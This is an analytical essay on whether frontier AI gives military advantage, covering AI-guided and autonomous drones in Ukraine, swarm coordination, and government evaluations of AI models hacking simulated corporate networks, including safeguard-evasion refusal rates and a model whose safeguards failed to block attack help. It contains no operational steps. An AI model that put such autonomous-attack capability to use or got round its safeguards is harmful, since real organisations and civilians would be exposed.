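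AI probably guided well under half of Ukraine's drone strikes at the start of 2026. In September, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). If half of all strikes had already used AI guidance in January, that share could at most have doubled, so the total number of strikes would have had to grow at least fivefold.

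### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best available figures come from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. For an army, this determines how many drones it has to launch. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

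This gives 15 drones when p is 15% and two when p is 75%. CSIS reports a similar change in the field, where one or two drones can now often do what used to take eight or nine.

These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial. Manufacturers have a reason to be optimistic, and crews may have saved their few guided drones for targets they expected to hit. The improvement from guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. Cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%, so guidance makes an ordinary pilot five or six times as likely to hit and a very good one about twice as likely.

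The bigger gain for ordinary pilots supports the absolute view, because it lets more people use the weapon. CSIS says that soldiers can learn to operate drones with automated features in 30 minutes to a day. An army that buys these drones no longer needs years to train a corps of expert pilots.

A maker of drone targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that it couldn't always confirm strikes visually, because jamming is heaviest around valuable targets. The company had delivered more than 10,000 units and said they had "definitely" destroyed three tanks, and had also made many strikes on supply targets. A hit rate can't be calculated from these figures because the company didn't say how many units crews had used.

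The September 2026 announcement came with a better test. Drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a Russian-language news report, a company passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed. If every system hits with the same probability h, the chance of passing is

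3h²(1 − h) + h³

This equals six sevenths when h is about 76%, in the middle of CSIS's range. But seven companies are too few to establish the figure precisely. If the true hit rate were only 60%, six or more of the seven would still pass about 23% of the time. Neither report of the trial mentions jamming or decoys, so performance in combat could be worse.

A system that hits 75% of the time has little room left to improve, which suggests a performance ceiling. But guidance helps only once the drone is close enough to lock on. Let r be the chance that it gets that far, so that

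p = r × h

If 90% of drones reach the target and 80% of those hit it, 72% of the drones launched score a hit. If the defender then learns to shoot down half of the drones that would have arrived, only 45% reach the target and 36% hit it. Perfect guidance would raise the hit rate only to 45%, so better software alone wouldn't make up for the loss.

### Finding the target

Target recognition software finds a target, such as a tank or a gun, in the camera's picture on its own, and either points it out to the operator or attacks it. CSIS says its range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

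Developers of autonomous drone software didn't need a frontier AI company. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit with a module the size of a bar of soap, recognises infantry, trucks, artillery and air defence systems. Its makers trained it on open-source data. The American drone company Skydio first developed its software to follow athletes. Ukrainian firms generally train small models on small datasets, partly because such models are quick to retrain.

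CSIS warns that target-recognition models must be retrained on a constant supply of real battlefield images to stay accurate, because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Target recognition is therefore a contest between the two sides, which is consistent with the relative view. But the scarce resource is recent images of the enemy's equipment. An army at war can collect them, while a distant rival with a hundred times its computing power may not have them.

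It is less certain how far this software has replaced people. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator to identify the target or to retrain the model for new surroundings. By April 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts needed for remote control. The drones also seemed to choose their own targets. This evidence is indirect but fairly strong, because an operator can't steer a drone without a link to it.

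Russia did this from far behind the frontier. Bondar finds that Russia builds applications on open-weight models from Western and Chinese developers rather than trying to compete in frontier AI. It plans to expand its domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, by 2030. Even one exaflop is small by frontier standards. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size that President Biden's executive order singled out, would occupy all of that capacity for more than three years.

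The V2U is therefore good evidence that an actor doesn't need frontier AI to field an autonomous weapon, though it does need chips. Russia relied on foreign components. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States, despite sanctions. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to control.

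The absolute threshold for recognition software also depends on which errors an army will accept, so software that one army finds unusable could be good enough for another. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to stay involved because a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Russia has kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties.

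### Making drones work together

In a true swarm, the drones divide the work among themselves. Suppose ten drones attack ten vehicles and each destroys whichever vehicle it dives at. If every drone chooses at random, several will choose the same one, and on average they destroy

10 × (1 − 0.9^10) = 6.5 vehicles

If the drones divide the ten targets among themselves, they destroy all ten. They can also arrive together, which may matter more, because a defence that can shoot down any single drone may not be able to shoot at fifty in the same minute.

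Dividing targets among drones is a fairly easy computing problem while their radio links work. It gets much harder when jammers cut the links, the swarm keeps losing drones, and each remaining drone sees a different part of the battlefield. CSIS thinks that fully developed swarms will require substantial advances in AI algorithms and communications, and found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine by early 2025. If research leadership matters anywhere in drone warfare, it probably matters in swarm coordination, although that research is not mainly about language models.

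Simple methods may achieve some of what a full swarm could. Bondar reports that V2U drones fly in groups and coordinate using visual markings, which doesn't require radio signals that could be jammed. She calls this "swarm-like", but it is much less advanced than a hundred drones planning an attack together.

China complicates attempts to measure military power by distance from the AI frontier. In Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University says Chinese academics frankly acknowledge in open literature that China cannot currently close its overall gap with the United States in military AI. The same article reports one Taiwan-based analyst's view that China may have surpassed the United States in AI for drone swarms. In January 2026 a Chinese military institution tested swarms in which,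 according to state television, one soldier supervised some 200 drones at once.

This is thin evidence for a Chinese lead. It consists of one analyst's tentative judgment and footage from state television, which has no reason to broadcast failed tests. Supervising 200 drones on a test range is also little evidence of how they would perform under jamming. A Chinese company was already flying 67 drones in unison at an air show in 2016, alongside an animated film of them destroying a missile launcher. Two American officials told the New York Times that China is developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input, but an army cannot use these systems while they are still in development.

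The same report has better evidence of American worry about a different kind of drone, unmanned combat aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets. After a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for these aircraft lagged China's. The American company Anduril began making similar aircraft in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. The US Air Force wants thousands of them through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

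If China does lead in swarms, a country's rank in general AI doesn't determine its rank in drones. The relative view could still be right, because China would be at the frontier for this particular task. China's lead would also be weak evidence about poorer countries, since Chinese language models are only months behind American ones and China has a huge electronics industry.

### How quickly an advantage fades

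Good AI is of little use in a drone whose radio is easily jammed, as Skydio learned in Ukraine. Its X2 drone, designed around American military requirements from the early 2010s, used fixed radio frequencies. When the company sent it to Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming broke its radio links, which damaged Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years and used what they learned to build a new model, the X10D, which can resist jamming.

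The spread of jamming made onboard AI more valuable. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says he hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and couldn't have done it without AI guidance. РБК-Украина reports that Ukraine's interceptors for Russian Shahed attack drones also increasingly steer themselves once an operator has locked on. Cheap guidance therefore helps both attacking drones and interceptors, and it is not obvious which benefits more.

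Each side also copies the other. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) gave this as one reason drones had not given either army a decisive edge. Russia was quick to adopt commercial and home-made attack drones. Ukraine tried to match Russia's purpose-built military drones but couldn't fully do so, because it couldn't simply buy the technology. CSIS adds that an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks, but that encrypted AI software slows the copying considerably.

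Monthly hit rates would show how long each advantage lasts, but armies keep them secret. A hypothetical example shows why frequent updates matter. Suppose new guidance software hits 75% of the time, enemy countermeasures halve that rate every six months, and each update restores it to 75%. An army that updates monthly would average about 71%, compared with about 41% for one that updates yearly.

Both armies in the example start with identical AI. The standard each has to meet keeps rising because the enemy adapts. An army meets it by getting data from the front into its software quickly, which doesn't require owning a frontier model. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, connects drone warfare with the "Red Queen effect", named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that the United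 States could face "shrinking windows of superiority" against rivals that adapt faster.

### Quantity against quality

Burdette and six colleagues at RAND think AI favours quantity over quality, which bears on whether the leader could win by building much better drones even if good guidance is cheap. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) also examines how AI might affect the contests between hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

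ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the argument, which uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. A force's strength in this model is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units:

strength = q × N²

Suppose one side has 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, and the other has 950 drones. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, so they win.

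RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. With the same budget, the side that buys robots gets 4.7 times as many aircraft and wins unless each enemy aircraft is more than 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal as each robot. The researchers doubt that anyone could get that far ahead of a sophisticated opponent. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had an advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51 in 1945, which they regard as close to the limit.

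This is a problem for the relative view, because a modest lead in AI would rarely make up for being heavily outnumbered. But the square law assumes all the aircraft can fight at once. If the 950 drones arrive in ten separate waves of 95, each wave has a strength of only 95², or 9,025, and the jets destroy every drone while losing about 17 jets. The advantage of numbers therefore depends on coordination, the least developed part of drone autonomy.

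The price comparison is also between a robot and a crewed jet. If both sides fly robots, the leader can also field them in large numbers, and its better software might then decide the battle. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues suggest in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (2026) that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. In either case, an army needs factories to build the drones, and cheaper AI training doesn't provide them.

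### The argument over a drone revolution

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) is much more sceptical and disputes three common claims about drones. It argues that drones do not favour the attacker, because they are vulnerable to jamming and air defence; that they do not make weak actors stronger, because they depend on expensive supporting equipment and skilled people; and that they do not make close combat unnecessary, because troops on the ground can still conceal themselves. The paper sees drones as part of a contest between hiders and finders that has shaped air warfare since at least the 1960s.

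They tested these arguments on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where many commentators had credited drones with the results. They found that electronic warfare, air defence and trained personnel mattered more than those commentators had recognised. They also concluded that a great power could rebalance a drone-heavy war by sending its ally air defences and people who can operate them.

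The argument has held up well in Ukraine for the large drones the study covers, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and stay in the air for a long time. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian air force pilot who gave a Gray Eagle, an American drone of this kind, a 90% chance of being shot down by Russian air defences.

By contrast, an army can lose most of the small drones that came to dominate the front and still benefit from using them. The claim that drones strengthen weaker actors looks much more plausible now than it did in 2022. Ukrainian soldiers turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons that eventually killed more people than artillery did, and automated guidance has reduced the skill needed to use them. But these drones also make it very dangerous for either side to advance, which makes the claim that drones favour the attacker look weaker.

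The claim about close combat is partly supported. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. But he was on the battlefield himself, and CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as Ukraine's aim, not something it has achieved.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war in Ukraine one of the largest military revolutions in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). He also founded a company that makes AI-enabled drones for Ukraine, so he isn't neutral. *The drone revolution?* argues that the debate leaves little room between believers and sceptics. Small drones can still matter even if Calcara and colleagues are right about large drones and the importance of countermeasures.

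### Stopping an army and conquering a country

There is a strong case that a fixed level of capability is enough for denial. Ukraine held off Russia with fewer soldiers and weapons, partly by using cheap drones, while remote-controlled boats kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet pinned down. Most of this needed very little AI, since only about one in 200 of the drones Ukraine built in 2024 was AI-enhanced. AI has mainly helped drones stay useful as jamming spread.

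Countries such as Turkey and Pakistan could reach the same level without frontier models, and the favourable exchange ratios that Gupta and Reddie describe would help them too. A small militia could buy the drones and perhaps the guidance kits, but it would find it harder to keep replacing drones and updating software against an adapting army. Probably far fewer actors could sustain denial than could carry out an attack.

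The evidence so far suggests that drones are not enough for conquest. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The remotely steered machines destroyed the positions, and the surviving ones returned behind Ukrainian lines, but troops would still have had to occupy the ground. Russia has large drone factories and probably an autonomous drone, yet it hasn't conquered Ukraine after more than four years of war. Nothing in the war suggests that drones could disarm a nuclear power.

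Ukraine could test whether a given level of drone autonomy stays effective by leaving some of the systems from the September 2026 trial without updates. Each month, crews could fly the old and updated systems in the same sector against the same targets. If the old systems still hit about 70% of the time a year later, an actor that reached this level could expect to keep its power for a while. If they fell to 20% while the updated ones stayed at 70%, the capability would last only as long as its owner could keep updating it. Researchers could then compare updates made with and without the help of frontier models to see whether being close to the frontier matters.

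Only an offensive could provide evidence about conquest. The defender would need its own jammers and interceptors, and the attacker's troops would have to hold the ground after its drones broke through. If only the side with better AI could do this repeatedly, that would be the first good evidence from a drone war for the relative view. If whichever side had more drones succeeded instead, manufacturing capacity would matter more than how close a side's AI was to the frontier.

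## Cyber operations

If better AI for defenders makes older AI for attackers useless in any kind of warfare, it should do so in cyber operations, and that would support the relative view. A software company can send a patch to all its customers on the same day, whereas no army can protect all its tanks from a new drone that quickly. Once a customer installs the patch, attacks that rely on the flaw no longer work against that customer.

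But many organisations take months to install repairs, and some run equipment that nobody has updated in years. A hacking ability that is obsolete against well-run targets can therefore still be sufficient against neglected ones.

### One opening is enough to get in

Suppose an organisation has n systems that an attacker can reach. Each has a probability w of containing a weakness that the attacker's AI can find and that nobody has repaired. The chance of at least one opening is

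1 − (1 − w)^n

If an attacker has a 1% chance (w) of finding a way into any one of 200 systems, its chance of getting into at least one is 87%. If the defender's stronger model finds the weaknesses first and the defender repairs 99 of every 100, w falls to 0.01% and the attacker's overall chance falls to 2%, even though its AI is no worse than before.

An attack tool stops working once the target fixes the flaw it exploits. An AI model that finds flaws stays useful longer, because new software keeps introducing new ones. It becomes obsolete only against defenders who check all their software, including what they already run, with a better model and fix the flaws they find.

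*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender. They include the claims that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. Both can be true of the same attack, because the attacker can enter through any opening but must then get past each inner barrier, on a network that the defender designed and can monitor. Lohn describes 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will help attack or defence.

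### Attacks on simulated companies

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Its test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference between three and six.

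In an attack this long, small improvements at each step compound. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance s of success, the chance of finishing would be s^32. A model would finish three attacks in ten if s were 96.3%, and six in ten if s were 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which a test of single steps might barely detect, would double the number of completed attacks.

The Last Ones was an easy target, though, because nobody was defending the network and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

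AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, in which the simulated company had stronger security and AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But on 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

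The models had advantages that a real attacker might not. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

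The contrast between the models is good evidence for the relative view on hard targets. An attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol would have made no progress against Zero Energy, while one with the next generation succeeded every time. But models from the spring could already breach a company with security like that of The Last Ones, and such a company is no safer because newer models can breach harder targets.

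Attacks are also cheap. The median run against Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A thousand runs at that price would cost less than many companies pay one security expert in a year. Defenders with access to the model could test their own networks for the same price, but they would also need people to fix the flaws it finds.

### How long followers take to catch up

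Open-weight models generally trail the frontier by a few months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test one skill. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

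A lag of a few months can still be a large gap when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that trails by L months can handle tasks that are

2^(−L / 4.7)

as long as those at the frontier. That is 55% for a lag of four months and 36% for seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than this trend, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

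The first evidence suggests that Chinese open-weight models hadn't caught up with the frontier in hacking by the end of July. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, to become the best open-weight model for hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's AI standards centre, found it significantly less capable than the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

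Followers' models are cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 700 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of ten with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the cheaper model fails by chance, or if the attacker has many targets and needs to breach only the weakest. They don't help against a single well-built network where the model gets stuck at the same point every time.

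### Repairs that arrive too late

The earlier comparison between the time a defence takes and the follower's lag treated the defence as something that arrives everywhere on one day. Software repairs spread gradually. Suppose a leading model finds a serious flaw, the software's maker publishes a repair at once, and an equally capable open-weight model appears L months later. Let u be the share of systems that nobody will ever repair and m the average number of months that the other owners take. If repairs arrive at a steady random rate, the share still open when the follower arrives is

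u + (1 − u) × e^(−L/m)

If 5% of systems are never fixed (u) and owners take two months on average to fix the rest (m), both invented values, 18% of systems are still open after four months and 8% after seven. If owners cut their average to two weeks, the share still open after four months is barely above 5%. A longer lag can't bring the share below 5%, because the systems that are never fixed will be open whenever the follower arrives. The threshold is absolute for those systems, while for the rest the result depends on whether owners fix them before the follower catches up.

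Even wealthy owners don't always install security updates on time. Singapore's Auditor-General found that four tested servers behind an investment system at GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, had not received security updates by their deadlines, according to Khaleej Times' *Governments warned* (2026). Utilities have a harder problem. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes old equipment in the energy sector that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and operational systems that are difficult to update at all. After the December test, the NCSC advised owners to deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them. Taking such a system offline is hard for a water company whose pumps depend on it.

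Better AI for defenders may make matters worse for a while. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* advises organisations to expect a surge of patches for flaws that have built up over decades. If a company can install 150 patches a month, and stronger models raise the number published from 100 to 300, its backlog grows by 150 a month, and attackers can learn of a flaw from each patch in the backlog. On the relative view, the defender's better model should find the flaws first, and it does here, but the company ends up more exposed than before.

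Recent attacks in Britain fit the absolute view better. Organisations there have reported many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that their tools let them do nothing ordinary attackers couldn't. The attacks were just faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC received more such reports in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, since the agency published guidance on these attacks that month.

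These reports can't show how often attackers with better models broke in undetected. State hackers who used a frontier model against a well-defended ministry would try hard to avoid detection.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

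This is an absolute threshold, because neither condition depends on what other models can do. The framework dates from December 2023, well before any model came close to meeting it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then in development. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

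The word "hardened" makes the threshold less fixed than it looks, because hardened systems change over time, unlike the 2021 tools that serve as the baseline for OpenAI's "High" level in biology. One purpose of a model like Astra is to help defenders harden their systems further. If they succeed, a model that met the threshold in 2026 might not meet it in 2028, even with the same capabilities. The threshold rises when defenders use better AI well, but not when rivals build better AI for attack.

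OpenAI's own experts also report that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In a separate test on 20 recent flaws, it used two previously unknown ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, set the model goals against real products currently on sale, without planting any weaknesses. Astra succeeded on 63% of easy tasks and 30% of medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large, but Astra still failed most of the medium tasks. Sol did about equally well on both kinds, so the difficulty labels may be rough.

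### Using a lead to buy time

A developer that reaches this level first can keep the strongest version away from most users while defenders prepare. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version has safeguards that refuse advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Users can try again after a refusal, so OpenAI also automatically monitors conversations and accounts.

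AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders who have to wait for access to a closed model get less time than the full lag. If open-weight models will catch up in four months and a hospital's security contractor has to wait two months for access, the contractor has two months to find and repair the hospital's weaknesses. If someone steals the closed model, the preparation time ends for all defenders.

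Restricting access to a model works best where one repair protects many people. If the makers of a popular browser are among the first testers, they can repair flaws for all their users, who don't need access themselves. Restricted access helps least with custom software made for a single factory or ministry, because no outside company maintains it. Lohn points out that small organisations can't afford large or highly skilled security teams, so the owners of such systems may be the last to get the model and the least able to use it.

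Withholding an AI can also delay ordinary defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. In Commey's model, the adversaries find substitutes sooner, though Commey assumed the rates for both groups and didn't measure them. The adversaries' substitutes may still be incomplete, since a model that is good at finding flaws isn't necessarily good at carrying out a whole attack.

Security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw. They usually tell the software's maker privately and wait before telling the public. Anthropic plans to cut its default wait for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 from January 2027, with some exceptions. A maker that needs 45 days to produce a repair would finish in time under the 90-day wait, but under the 30-day wait its customers would be exposed for 15 days after the flaw became public. The shorter wait makes sense if it pushes makers to repair flaws faster,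 or if attackers' models would soon find the flaw anyway.

Defenders can use the time well if they have staff to spare. For example, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers had frontier models search their research platform for configuration mistakes.

### What researchers should measure

Follower lag is now fairly well measured, but it needs to be compared with repair times. Researchers could take a few hundred serious flaws and record four dates for each: when a frontier model first finds it, when the maker publishes a repair, when 99% of affected systems have installed the repair, and when an open-weight model can first exploit the flaw unaided. If 99% of systems were usually repaired before an open-weight model could exploit the flaw, followers would usually be too late, and the relative view would be right about most targets. If a tenth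 of systems were still unrepaired by then, a fixed level of hacking ability would stay useful.

Besides counting the systems that are patched late, researchers would need to know what share of them belongs to ports, power grids, railways and armed forces, because a late patch matters more in a power station than in an office printer. Governments could collect this data privately, since a public list would help attackers.

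AISI could test the other part of the question with two copies of its existing Zero Energy network, leaving one unchanged and having defenders with the newest AI maintain the other. Every three months, it would run the same version of GPT-6 Astra against both. If Astra's success rate on the maintained copy fell from 100% to near zero within about six months, Astra's current ability would be obsolete against careful defenders by the time open-weight models matched it. If Astra kept succeeding, even good defenders would have to assume that followers could soon do the same. The first improvements to the maintained copy would be easy, because the original network lacked recent security updates and had no one responding to alarms. Adding these two defences separately would show which matters more.

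### Whether hacking can win a war

No cyber attack has clearly decided a war by itself. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, but Iran replaced them. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv. Lohn thinks the limited role of cyber attacks in that invasion gives some support to the view that hacking offers an attacker less than people once assumed. He also warns that this view may undervalue the information hackers collect over years, which can matter a great deal in a war without anyone seeing its effect.

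Most victims recover. In November 2026 an attack, apparently with AI tools, disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, but regular benefits and pensions continued as normal. If attackers knock out a share h of a country's important systems each month and each takes r days to restore, the average share out of action is roughly

h × r / 30

If attackers disable 20% of a country's systems each month, about 2% are down at any time if restoring a system takes three days, and 20% if it takes a month. AI could greatly increase the share that attackers disable. But recovery time depends on backups, spare equipment and practised staff, which a country can improve without frontier AI. An invader also has to use the disruption while it lasts, which takes troops or aircraft that a small group doesn't have.

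Hacking is also an awkward way to deter a stronger enemy. Lohn notes that a less advanced country might threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one, which could give it some power of denial. But a state that proves it can switch off a particular power grid shows the grid's owner what to repair, whereas it can display a missile at a parade without losing the ability to use it.

The leading state has a similar problem, because its advantage may not last. Lohn also considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. One is that superiority is fleeting. Zero Energy is a small example, since AISI expected the network to withstand the year's new models and two of them got through. A state with the best model might get into a rival's military networks, but the rival can close the openings it finds, and within a few months its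 own AI will be as good as the model used against it. To gain a decisive advantage in the strict sense, the leader would have to disable the rival's nuclear forces in that time, and their control systems are among the best-defended targets. An attacker with AI well behind the frontier would have little chance against them.

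## Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear warhead that could destroy a city in 1980 could do the same today, whatever AI the city's government has. But a state can retaliate only with the warheads that survive an enemy's first attack, and how many survive depends on how well the enemy can find and hit them. Nuclear deterrence therefore has one part that fits the absolute view and another that fits the relative view.

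Suppose an enemy will hold back only if it expects n warheads to reach its cities. Suppose also that a share s of a state's warheads would survive a first strike and get past the enemy's defences. The state then needs an arsenal of

n / s

Suppose that deterring a rival requires n warheads to reach their targets, and that a fraction s of a state's warheads would get through. If n is 10 and s is 50%, the state needs 20 warheads. If s is only 1%, it needs 1,000. The rival's progress in AI hardly changes n, because having better AI doesn't make the rival value its cities less, but it could change s a great deal.

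### Why more bombs added little

The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the absolute view in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), within a year of Hiroshima. He argued that if an aggressor had to fear retaliation, even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the damage it would suffer. A good chance of retaliation would be enough. Having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference, and even a defence that shot down nine out of ten planes would not save the defender's cities.

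Brodie allowed for exceptions. A state that alone had the bomb would not have to fear retaliation in kind. A state could also gain an enormous lead in the aircraft or rockets that carried its bombs, but only up to "a certain common level", a performance ceiling beyond which further progress might matter little. He never thought that owning bombs was enough, and wanted the retaliatory force spread over many remote sites and kept underground where possible.

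The political scientist Robert Jervis later called the ability to destroy the other side's cities "an absolute, not a relative" capability (quoted in McGinnis-Welsh, *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*), almost the same terms used in the modern debate about AI. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, defend this position for today's arsenals. They think a state needs a force that can survive any first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage, and that anything more looks like preparation for an attack and provokes rivals to respond.

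Preble and Ruiz limit their argument to attacks on a state's own territory. A promise to defend an ally is harder to believe, because few people are sure that the United States would accept the destruction of Boston to defend Berlin.

Matthew Kroenig, the best-known defender of nuclear superiority, argues that a state with a stronger arsenal expects less damage from a nuclear war and is therefore more willing to take risks in a crisis. McGinnis-Welsh reports that David Logan repeated the analysis with better measures than warhead counts and found that superiority had no significant effect on how crises ended. This is good evidence against building more warheads than a rival has, but much weaker evidence about AI, because there have been very few crises in which one side was confident that it could disarm the other.

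### How better guidance weakened the silo

In the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter identified the weak point in the absolute view. His RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* discusses a popular example in which ten hydrogen bombs are enough to deter an aggressor. The example assumes that all ten would reach their targets, but Wohlstetter argued that they probably wouldn't, since the bombers carrying them would first have to survive a huge attack.

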